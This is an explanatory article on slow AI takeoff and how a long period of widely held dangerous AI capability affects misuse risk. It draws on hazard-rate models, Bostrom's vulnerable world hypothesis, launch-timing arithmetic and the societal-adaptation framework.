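# Slow AI takeoff and the risk from a long period of widely held dangerous capability

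## What slow takeoff means and which AI capabilities count as dangerous

AI *takeoff* is the transition from AI systems roughly as capable as people to systems far more capable than people at almost everything. A slow takeoff takes years or decades, while a fast one might take days. Researchers who worry about AI escaping human control have mostly preferred a slow takeoff, because it gives them time to study real systems and fix their flaws before the systems become too powerful to fix.

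A slow takeoff is less reassuring to those who worry mainly about human misuse of AI. Well before an AI could take over the world, it might be able to help a state, a terrorist group or one skilled individual kill a very large number of people. In a slow takeoff, such systems would exist for a long time, and more and more people would probably be able to use them. People disagree about whether this makes a slow takeoff dangerous or whether the extra years allow societies to protect themselves.

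### Takeoff speed

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord define the speed of takeoff as the time between the first AI near human level and the first that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. In their fast scenarios this takes months, weeks or days, and in their slow ones years or decades. They also allow a second endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work. The two endpoints could be years apart, since a superhuman system in a data centre does not by itself replace lorry drivers. The first is probably more useful for assessing danger.

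Other authors define slow and fast takeoff somewhat differently. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) distinguishes them by where the progress happens. A fast takeoff is a breakthrough within a small group, and a slow takeoff is a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cites his comparison of slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution happening 10 to 100 times faster, and suggests that output might grow by 10 to 30% a year before speeding up further. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a slow takeoff on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale lasts decades to centuries and a moderate one months to years, so a five-year takeoff is slow for Cotton-Barratt and Ord but moderate for Bostrom. For analysing misuse, the useful definition is the one based on calendar time,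 in years or decades, because attacks take time to plan and defences take time to build.

Forecasters do not generally expect a takeoff that slow. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models AI progress, has published forecasts for the stretch from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives their medians as 9 to 18 months and their 90th percentiles as 3.6 to 15.5 years. A stretch of many years is a minority case there, though hardly a remote one. (The stretch is also narrower than a whole takeoff, which ends well beyond the top human experts.)

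A slow takeoff tends to leave many developers and users close to the front. Suppose the leading developer stays six months ahead of the next one. If takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader finishes before the second developer has made much progress. If it lasts ten years, the second developer is behind by only a twentieth of the takeoff, and several others are probably not far behind it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give two reasons why more people end up with powerful systems in a slow takeoff. A commercial developer is likely to license copies of its system for various uses, which adds users, and competitors have time to catch up with systems of their own. A world with many powerful systems and owners instead of one is usually called *multipolar*.

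They list advantages of a multipolar world, though they do not claim it is better overall. They say it probably keeps something close to the existing balance of power for a while and depends less on any single system working as intended. Their essay does not cover what the many participants might deliberately do with such systems.

### Ordinary misuse, harmful capability and takeover

People already use AI for ordinary misuse, such as fraud. A fraudster can have a chatbot write a thousand convincing emails to pensioners. The total damage from such fraud can be large, but each act does limited damage, and banks, courts and police forces have long experience of the crime even if the tool is new.

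*Harmful capability* is an AI system's ability to substantially help a user cause mass casualties or very large damage. One example would be a system that could guide someone with modest training in biology through obtaining, growing and releasing a pandemic pathogen, and correct their mistakes. Another would be a system that could find and combine software flaws well enough for a small team to shut down a country's power grid for weeks.

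The definition depends heavily on the word "substantial", because even a library gives a would-be poisoner some help. The test has to be what a user can do with the system that they could not have done without it, and this varies by user. A state weapons laboratory may gain almost nothing from a system that would greatly help a lone graduate student. Harmful capability therefore arrives at different times for different users, and the danger thresholds that the leading AI companies publish are attempts to set a clear cutoff where the real boundary is blurred.

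*Takeover-capable AI* is AI that could overpower all other actors, either on its own initiative or for a controller such as a government or a company's chief executive. For example, it might run its own weapons research and disable every rival state's arsenal before any of them could respond.

Most people in this debate expect AI to be able to cause great harm before it can take over, and they have decent reasons. Killing many people requires one success against one weak point, whereas taking over requires beating every serious opponent and then keeping control. Christiano's argument for slow takeoff also supports this order. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. He also thinks that an AI somewhat less intelligent than the most intelligent kind would bring almost as much military capability.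 Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that some challenges will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence (a far-superhuman AI that reliably does what people want) to help with them.

The *interval* is the time between the first AI with harmful capability and the first takeover-capable AI. It is related to takeoff but can start and end earlier. A system could be dangerous in virology while still being worse than most people at running an office, so the interval can start before takeoff. It can also end before takeoff does, because a system might be able to take over before it outdoes humans in almost all areas. A slow takeoff will usually mean a long interval, while in a takeoff of a few days both thresholds might fall in the same week, leaving hardly any interval.

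Governments could also lengthen this interval deliberately. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040. Under the plan, as Gan (2026) outlines it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. AI at that level seems likely to have harmful capability, in which case the world would spend at least five years inside the interval. The plan also confines training to audited computing clusters, but the number of people who could use the paused systems unsupervised is a separate matter, and perhaps a more important one for misuse.

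### Misuse and holders

Misuse here means people using AI to do harm. It excludes harm from an AI pursuing its own aims, which is usually called misalignment or loss of control. The two problems need different remedies, and solving one does not solve the other. An AI that follows its user's instructions perfectly poses no loss-of-control problem, but it would help an attacker unless it also refused harmful requests.

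A *holder* is any actor able to use a given harmful capability without effective supervision by someone else. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) or stolen a copy of a closed model is a holder of whatever harmful capabilities it has. A customer of a closed service is not a holder as long as the provider notices and refuses dangerous requests. If someone publishes a reliable way around the refusals, everyone who can use it becomes a holder. The provider is also a holder unless a government or another party effectively supervises it.

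The number of people who hold a dangerous capability can differ from the number of AI users or developers, a distinction missing from the multipolar picture. A system with a hundred million licensed users may have far fewer holders, and a single developer with careless security may have created thousands of them. Being a holder also implies nothing about intentions. The great majority of people with access to something lethal never try to use it on anyone, and what fraction would is an empirical question.

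### State risk and step risk

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a monthly rate. In his example, a hazard rate of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. The total is slightly below 12% because each month's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier.

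EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with the distinction between state risks and step risks. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. Asteroids are the standard example. If nobody deflects them, the chance that one of a given size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. A *step risk*, which Toby Ord calls transition risk, comes from making a transition, and its size generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. The standard example is the launch of the first superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) describes this risk as a spike. It stops accumulating after the launch because either the launch ends in catastrophe or the new system is aligned and powerful enough to remove the remaining dangers.

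Gan's model puts both kinds into one equation for the hazard at time *t*:

$$\lambda(t) = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\,\right]e^{-S}$$

*F* is the capability of the most advanced AI, *Ḟ* is the rate at which it rises, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. *h(F)* is the state hazard of having AI of that capability in use, and *k(F)Ḟ* is the step hazard of training a more capable AI whose properties nobody knows yet.

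If *S* is held fixed and progress runs at half the speed, the world spends twice as long at every level of capability, so the state part of the total doubles. The step part doesn't change, because it is half as large each month over twice as many months. Slowing down would then only add risk, unless it also changes *S*. With Gan's numbers, each year of safety research at the ordinary pace multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36, and a slower developer has done more years of research by the time it reaches each level. Gan chose these numbers to fit a scenario and doesn't offer them as estimates, so the equation is useful for little beyond showing how the parts change. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the same point about exposure for technology in general, arguing that acceleration may raise the risk per period in the short run but reduces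 the time spent at each technology level.

A slow takeoff gives researchers and governments more time to prepare for AI that is capable of taking over, which can lower the risk of a takeover. It also lengthens the period before such AI arrives, when many people already hold dangerous capabilities, and so can raise the risk that someone uses them to cause harm.

McAleese put rough figures on a trade-off of this kind. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that by about one percentage point. By those estimates, delay is worthwhile as long as a year of waiting adds less than about one percentage point of existential risk from everything else. He puts the risk from all natural hazards at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year, which is far below that threshold.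 Human misuse of advanced technology could much more plausibly exceed it. His threshold does not apply directly to every misuse catastrophe, though, because it counts only existential ones, and an attack that killed ten million people would not be one. Weighing such attacks against a failed launch of a superintelligence requires deciding how many of them would be as bad, and a model of hazard rates cannot settle that.

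Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, stresses the harm of waiting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that for people now alive, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A serious risk of misuse during the wait would add to that harm.

Gan's equation also needs two changes before it fits misuse. His catastrophe is an AI failure or a loss of control, so his state hazard depends on how capable the best AI is and how much safety researchers have learned. When progress pauses, the step hazard stops and the state hazard can only fall as knowledge grows. For misuse, the state hazard must also depend on the number of holders, and it can rise during a pause because that number can grow from ten to ten thousand in five years even if the best AI does not improve. *S* would also have to measure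 how well societies can block, detect and survive attacks, which may not improve nearly as fast as Gan assumes safety research does.

### Does a longer interval make a misuse catastrophe more or less likely?

Adding years to the end of a period of widely held dangerous capability can never lower the total chance of a misuse catastrophe during that period, because the hazard rate cannot be negative. At best, the extra years add almost no risk. A longer period is safer overall only if the slower pace also lowered the hazard earlier on, for instance because vaccines and software repairs were ready when each new capability appeared. Whether more time helps therefore depends on the order in which attack and defence improve, and defence may not improve soon enough.

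The risk from a slow takeoff depends on how long the period of dangerous AI capabilities lasts, how quickly these capabilities spread from the leading developers to others, how many of those who gain them would try to cause mass harm, and how likely an attempt is to succeed. The chance of success depends on how fast defences improve and in which countries, because a pathogen released in the country with the weakest health system can still reach the others.

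## The argument that danger adds up with time and with the number of holders

The case against a long interval is mostly that small risks add up. A risk that looks negligible for one holder in one year can become large when many holders keep the capability for many years, and a slow takeoff tends to increase both the number of holders and the number of years.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

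Suppose each holder has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance that one holder gets through one year without causing one is 1 − *p*. With *N* holders over *T* years there are *N* × *T* such holder-years, and the world avoids catastrophe only if all of them pass quietly. If the holder-years are independent of one another and *p* never changes, these chances multiply, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

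$$1-(1-p)^{N \times T}$$

If, for illustration, 100 holders each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5% over one year, 39% over five, and 63% over ten. With 200 holders, it reaches 63% in five years, because the total risk depends only on the number of holders multiplied by the number of years.

As with Gan's monthly hazard, doubling the exposure does not quite double the chance of at least one catastrophe. But the expected number of catastrophes rises in proportion to exposure, from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1 in this example. Someone who cares about total deaths should probably use the expected number, because it also counts catastrophes after the first.

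The number of holders is unlikely to stay fixed. If there are 10 in the first year and the number doubles annually, the first five years contain 310 holder-years, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 27%. The sixth year adds 320 holder-years and raises the cumulative chance to 47%. When a capability spreads this fast, the last year of the period is about as dangerous as all the earlier years together.

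By the same arithmetic, keeping the total risk low over a long period requires a very small risk in each century. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century. (He gives 1.6 in a million, though the formula gives 1.8.) By his account, many effective altruists put the present risk above 10% per century.

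Total risk is much easier to keep low over a few years, but the risk in every period must still be very low. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% over 500 holder-years, *p* must be no more than about 1 in 50,000 a year, fifty times lower than in the example. With 1,000 holders over twenty years, the limit is about 1 in 2 million. If the risk in one year is 5%, the total is at least 5%, however safe the other years are.

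Thorstad makes this point to criticise high estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. He prefers to reason about the risk per century, because people today can't do much about risk in the distant future. That objection is weaker for a period of five or ten years, since a government could plausibly influence every year of it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The formula doesn't show that *p* is above zero for anyone, or that there would be many holders. Bostrom argues for both in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

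Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. He asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

Bostrom imagines a history in which people could make nuclear bombs from glass, metal and batteries. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had then banned nuclear physics, some of the excluded students would have guessed the reason, someone would have leaked it, and scientists abroad would have found it independently. Confiscating all the glass, metal and batteries would have been nearly impossible.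 Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, societies survive under pervasive surveillance and harsh punishment. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left its present "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from committing a serious crime. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy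 civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A capability can be harmful and still fall far short of this threshold, since 15% of the population is more than a billion people. He considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

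The argument that *p* is above zero rests on how much people's characters vary. For almost any action, however cruel or self-defeating, a small fraction of people will choose it, whether from hatred, revenge, greed or mental illness. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is willing to destroy a city and cannot be deterred. At exactly one in a million, a randomly chosen group of 100 holders has a 0.01% chance of containing such a person. A group of one million has a 63% chance, and three million a 95% chance. Attack records may support a quite different fraction, but a large enough group of holders will probably still include someone willing.

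### Why one willing holder can be enough

The number of willing holders needed for a catastrophe depends on the weapon. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people working for a year could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could, with the same effort, make a biological agent that kills billions of people after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group anywhere has to succeed. One release could be enough because a pathogen spreads by itself after the first infections, whereas a nuclear attacker needs another bomb for each city.

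Ordinary protections do badly against this kind of threat because they mostly work on typical people. Laws, moral education and the fear of prison might stop 999 out of every 1,000 potential attackers, but with a pathogen of this kind, the remaining one is enough to cause a catastrophe. Even certain arrest would not deter people who accept their own death.

Unlike individuals, states are few, and their leaders seldom want to destroy the world. Bostrom notes that a handful of actors with nuclear weapons would not be very alarming if only one such actor in a million would launch a first strike. The danger comes when incentives are strong enough to make ordinary leaders attack, for example because each side fears the other will strike first. So it is misleading to give a state the same fixed *p* as an individual, since its chance of attacking depends on what other states have and seem likely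 to do.

Bostrom's reasoning also weakens the case for modest restrictions. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether a given technology would need one attacker or a hundred thousand to devastate civilisation, so he spreads his uncertainty roughly evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of would-be attackers lowers that number by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it helps only if the number required falls within that narrow range.

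The same should hold for halving the number of holders or the length of the interval. In the example above, going from 1,000 holder-years to 500 cut the risk from 63% to 39%. But if *p* were 0.001%, the risk would fall only from 1% to 0.5%, and if *p* were 10%, catastrophe would be practically certain either way. When *p* is uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more, a modest cut in the number of holders should reduce the expected risk relatively little, while keeping the number at ten instead of ten thousand should reduce it a good deal more.

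Such large reductions may be feasible early on. Bostrom observes that a new destructive technology might need specialist skills and equipment for several years before an average person could use it. Screening the staff of a certain kind of laboratory during those years could make a real difference, and it would leave time to prepare other protections before the technology spreads.

### When to stop waiting

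If danger accumulates while the world waits, a safe superintelligence that ended the danger would be more valuable the sooner it came, but an early launch is more likely to fail. A simple model of this trade-off assumes that a successful launch permanently ends all danger, that a failed one ends humanity, and that the only aim is to maximise the chance of success.

Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that humanity survives until time *t* without a launch. With a background hazard of *L* per year, *S* falls at the rate *L*, so *S′* = −*LS*. Let *w*(*t*) be the chance that a launch at time *t* succeeds. The overall chance of reaching safety by launching at *t* is *S* × *w*, and its rate of change is

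$$\frac{d}{dt}(Sw) = S'w + Sw' = S\,(w' - Lw)$$

This is positive as long as *w′*/*w*, the proportional growth per year in the chance of success, is greater than *L*, the background hazard. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which is the best time to launch.

Now suppose the risk of a failed launch, *q* = 1 − *w*, falls at a steady rate *k*. Then *w′* = *kq*, and substituting gives *kq* = *L*(1 − *q*). The risk worth accepting is therefore

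$$q^* = \frac{L}{L+k}$$

With *L* = 0.1% and *k* = 10% a year, *q\** is about 1%. With *L* = 1% it is about 9%, and with *L* = 10% it is 50%.

Misuse affects the best time to launch through *L*. Suppose that each of the 100 holders again has a 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one catastrophe in a hundred ends humanity. Then *L* is about 0.1% a year. If a launch today would have a 50% chance of failing, the best wait is about 39 years, with a 95% overall chance of reaching safety. With 1,000 holders, *L* rises to about 1%, the best wait falls to 17 years, and the overall chance falls to 77%. So wider access to dangerous AI makes it rational to gamble sooner on a less reliable superintelligence, even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival.

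The model also implies that McAleese's threshold of one percentage point of added risk per year of waiting is too low. With his 50% chance of a successful launch, improving by one point a year, *w′*/*w* is 2%. The threshold is therefore a hazard of 2% a year, because half of the worlds lost during the wait would have been lost at launch anyway.

The rule compares each moment only with the next, so it can mislead if the hazard is about to fall. If the coming year is dangerous but large vaccine factories will open after it, waiting through that year might still be best. If the hazard never falls below some positive level, humanity should eventually launch whatever the risk, because waiting forever would make extinction certain.

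A government that fears its own destruction would also use a higher *L* than humanity as a whole should. With *L* at 1% for the government and 0.1% for humanity, the government would launch once the risk of failure fell to 9%, although the best level for humanity is 1%. Sharing a safety technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8% could then do harm, because the government would launch while the risk was still well above 1%.

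Bostrom's 2026 paper on optimal timing uses nearly the same trade-off but counts the deaths of everyone now alive. He puts their ordinary mortality at 2.5% a year, which means about 40 more years of life on average. If the risk of failure falls by 10% a year, his formula gives an acceptable risk of about 19%, compared with 1% in the model based on extinction.

He then divides the wait into the time before a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and the time between its completion and full deployment. Safety research should progress fastest just after completion, because researchers can then study the real system. For many settings he therefore recommends reaching AGI capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years. He also argues for keeping the pause short because, if death rates change sharply around then, he expects they will more likely rise than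 fall. One reason is that specialised systems could spread the ability to make new bioweapons.

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could do harm. It could prolong exposure to the dangers of existing AI, which more advanced AI might have helped to reduce. It could move development to less cooperative states or into military programmes, or let hardware pile up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. He finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends once a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months.

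Misuse has to be extreme to change his conclusions much. When he doubles mortality from 2.5% to 5% a year, which adds roughly 200 million deaths a year, the best pauses get only modestly shorter. If each catastrophe killed ten million people, the 100 holders in the example would add about one million expected deaths a year. The exposure argument therefore has little influence on timing if every death counts equally and only people now alive matter, but much more if the goal is humanity's survival, as in the simpler model.

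### Whether faster progress lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the same accumulation for technology in general. Their hazard rate δ depends on the level of technology *A*. Total risk *X* is the hazard added up over all time, and the probability of survival is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>. The same total can be added up over technology levels instead of years:

$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

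Each level of technology contributes its hazard multiplied by the time spent at that level, so moving through a range of levels twice as fast halves that range's contribution. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough for the sum of these contributions to be finite, acceleration lowers the total risk. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Halting technology permanently is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard then stays positive forever. The paper compares this to sending the world back to 1924 again and again, so that it keeps repeating the nuclear standoffs of the last century.

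This gives no reason to think that the hazard will fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn to policy. They argue that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. The hazard would then rise and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar curve in economics. The abstract of a December 2025 version concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

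Thorstad has criticised an earlier form of this argument. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model, in which technology raises the hazard, withstands his criticism.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a version of its model in which AI runs the world, nothing is done to reduce existential risk, and the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Under steady growth the hazard then rises by the same amount every year, so a period twice as long carries about four times the total risk.

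Even in this version, doubling the growth rate would halve the risk endured before consumption reaches any given level, which weakens the case for slower growth. The two models differ mainly in what happens afterwards. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model the hazard can fall towards zero, whereas in this version it keeps rising and catastrophe is inevitable. Hurrying through a long dangerous period makes sense only if it ends in something safer, such as a superintelligence that works as intended and that nobody abuses.

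Some exceptions to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result apply directly to AI. Their basic result covers cases where every technology that affects the hazard accelerates in balance. In one of their counterexamples, protection improves with calendar time, however fast technology grows. The hazard is *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* = (1 + *t*)<sup>−2</sup> measures remaining vulnerability. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>0.5</sup>, the total hazard over all time is 2 and humanity survives with a probability of about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>, the total is infinite and survival is impossible. Hospitals, treaties and the supply of trained epidemiologists may well improve with calendar time in this way, however fast AI advances.

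Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on step risk, because running dangerous experiments at the same time can be worse than running them one after another. Their policy conclusions also depend on governments responding well, and bad enough policy could reverse them. Their result is therefore a decent argument against slowing all technology, but a weaker one for speeding up AI in particular.

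### What correlation between holders changes

The formula for 100 holders is correct only if *p* is constant and the holders decide independently, so that an attack by one does not change the chance of an attack by another. Neither condition is realistic, and relaxing them can change the totals a lot.

Suppose the average annual chance is still 0.1% but depends on something that all holders share. A war might be under way, or an apocalyptic movement might be growing. The holders might also all rely on the same AI model, which either gives correct instructions for a weapon or makes the same mistake for everyone. Say that in nine worlds out of ten the annual chance is zero, and that in the tenth it is 1%. Over five years with 100 holders, the results compare as follows:

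| Over five years | Independent holders | Holders with a shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of at least two | 9% | 10% |
| Chance of at least five | 0.02% | 6% |

For the same average *p*, correlation makes a first catastrophe much less likely but a cluster of catastrophes much more likely. It therefore reduces the danger if a single pathogen could end civilisation, and increases it if societies could absorb one attack but not five in quick succession.

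A shared cause also weakens the claim that every additional holder adds danger. Doubling the holders from 100 to 200 then raises the chance of at least one catastrophe only from 9.9% to 10.0%, because the new holders add no risk in the nine safe worlds and a catastrophe was already almost certain in the dangerous one. The expected number of catastrophes still doubles.

One attack can also lead to others. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack in his "easy nukes" world, the idea would be familiar everywhere and more people would try it. This would increase the number of later attacks without changing the chance of the first. A shocked government might instead impose strict controls in response, which would reduce the number of later attacks.

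Time can also matter less than the formula implies. Multiplying by *T* assumes that every holder poses a new risk each year. But suppose the 0.1% is the share of holders who want to cause a catastrophe, and that they would all succeed in their first year. Then 100 holders have a 9.5% chance of causing one in the first year, and the next four years add no risk. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because people become radicalised, change their minds and sometimes need years to prepare. The more fixed people's willingness is, the more the danger comes from new holders rather than from the passage of time.

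Finally, *p* itself will drift. It could rise as better AI lets less skilled attackers succeed, or fall if defences improve faster.

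## The argument that a slower transition gives society time to adapt

The risk from widely held dangerous AI accumulates more slowly if each holder becomes less dangerous over time, and societies usually do get better at limiting the harm from new technologies. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point to road collisions involving pedestrians and to smoking in Britain, both of which rose and later fell. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce the collisions. People who favour a slow takeoff expect societies to learn to block and survive harmful uses of AI in a similar way, and they think this learning takes years that a fast takeoff would not provide.

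### Why many people prefer a slow takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that because nobody knows quite what form advanced AI will take, safety techniques developed now may be useless for the systems that are eventually built. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have years to work with a much better idea of the threat, which could make their work several times more valuable.

Proponents of a slower transition put particular weight on the spread of concern. If people can see powerful AI coming, public support for safety might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total amount of safety work might be hundreds of times larger than before. A slow takeoff also leaves more time for research in which each result depends on the last. Finally, proponents argue that a slow takeoff makes a multipolar world more likely, which would probably preserve a balance of power.

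They advise pushing for a slow takeoff whenever there is a chance to influence the speed, but aiming most safety research at fast takeoffs, where less work will get done and so each extra piece of research matters more. They prefer a slow takeoff so strongly that they suggest people should perhaps favour AI modelled on the brain, even though it would be harder to understand and control, because its opacity might also keep it from improving itself quickly.

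In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now. AI would therefore have transformed the economy before anyone built superintelligence, and he concludes that a slow takeoff means larger effects sooner. In an online exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, objected that the effects come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He thinks a slow takeoff usually means later effects, measured from today.

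OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that a slower takeoff gives people more time to learn by experience how to make AI safe and how to adapt. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the best case its two writers can for his position, though they do not fully accept it. It argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because governments tend to regulate in response to what they can already see, and people learn to handle a technology partly by using it. A gradual process also gives humanity more attempts at deploying AI safely.

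### Which of these reasons apply to misuse

Most of this reasoning is about misaligned AI, and it carries over to misuse unevenly.

A slower transition would help aim some defensive research better, but not all of it. An engineer protecting a power grid cannot know exactly which software flaws a future AI will find. But a vaccine factory is useful against a new pathogen whether the pathogen's maker learned from a chatbot or a textbook, so governments could build a good deal of biological defence now, without waiting for a takeoff to show them what they face.

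Wider concern should carry over well, since voters probably find terrorists and hackers easier to imagine than a misaligned AI. It is less clear that concern leads to action. Yudkowsky used Covid-19 as his counterexample. In 2021 the whole world was alarmed, yet the US drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace, and nobody scrambled to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had mostly got their doses. He meant this as a criticism of Christiano's picture of the years before superintelligence, but it is more damaging for misuse, because a pandemic is one of the catastrophes in question. (Covid also offers some encouragement, since vaccines reached the public within about a year, far faster than for earlier diseases.)

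Learning from experience also requires incidents that people survive. Yudkowsky pointed out that a smaller attack, in which someone flew a light aircraft into a building and killed 100 people, did not have to come before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Defenders will get plenty of practice from fraud and minor hacking, but they might get none with a pandemic pathogen before the first serious release.

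Having many developers makes it harder for one AI or one owner to dominate, but it mostly increases the risk from widely held capability, because each developer may be another holder of a dangerous model or another place from which one can leak. The two writers reconstructing Altman's case concede that a slow takeoff probably means more actors and more proliferation. They think starting soon would partly offset this, because the leading developers would still be a few mostly Western companies that could coordinate. Coordination would help with a race between companies, but a single open-weight release would still create holders all over the world.

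The large early effects that Christiano describes probably include harmful capability, so the dangerous period would also begin earlier. But defenders would enter it with a richer economy and capable AI of their own. How much that AI helps depends on what slows defence down. Yudkowsky says people could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would gain very little. Where protection depends on permits, factories and public consent, AI may speed up an attacker's planning much more than the defenders' response.

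### How adaptation works

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They contrast it with measures that change which capabilities exist or who can use them. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

Proponents of adaptation expect controls on capabilities to weaken with time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from other models once they have the weights. The main attraction of adaptation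 over a long transition is that it still works after a capability has spread.

The framework divides the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, one of them uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. Adaptation covers the last three:

- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use less likely, by making it more difficult or by credibly threatening punishment.
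- *Defence* takes the harmful use as given and makes the initial harm less likely or smaller.
- *Remedy* takes the initial harm as given and limits the damage that follows.

One of their examples is cyberterrorism. Suppose a small group uses an AI system to find a flaw in a regional power grid's control software. The group may be more willing to attack than a state because it is less accountable and fears retaliation less. The use is the attack, the initial harm is the blackout, and the impact might include deaths in hospitals, large economic losses or an international conflict. Hackers have already disabled electrical grids in Ukrainian cities without AI, but they had the resources of a state.

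For avoidance, governments could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists together, and get better at spotting intruders in infrastructure systems before they act. For defence, utilities could use AI to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them, and share what they learn to protect other utilities. For remedy, hospitals could keep backup power, cities could practise restarting the grid, and compensation schemes could spread the costs. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work.

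The effects of the three measures multiply, so if avoidance stops half of attempted attacks, defence defeats half of the rest, and remedy keeps half of the successful attacks from becoming catastrophes, one attempt in eight ends in catastrophe. Three measures that each work half the time can therefore protect as well as a single measure that works seven times in eight. The combined protection would probably be somewhat weaker in practice, because a group skilled enough to escape detection is also more likely to get past the defences.

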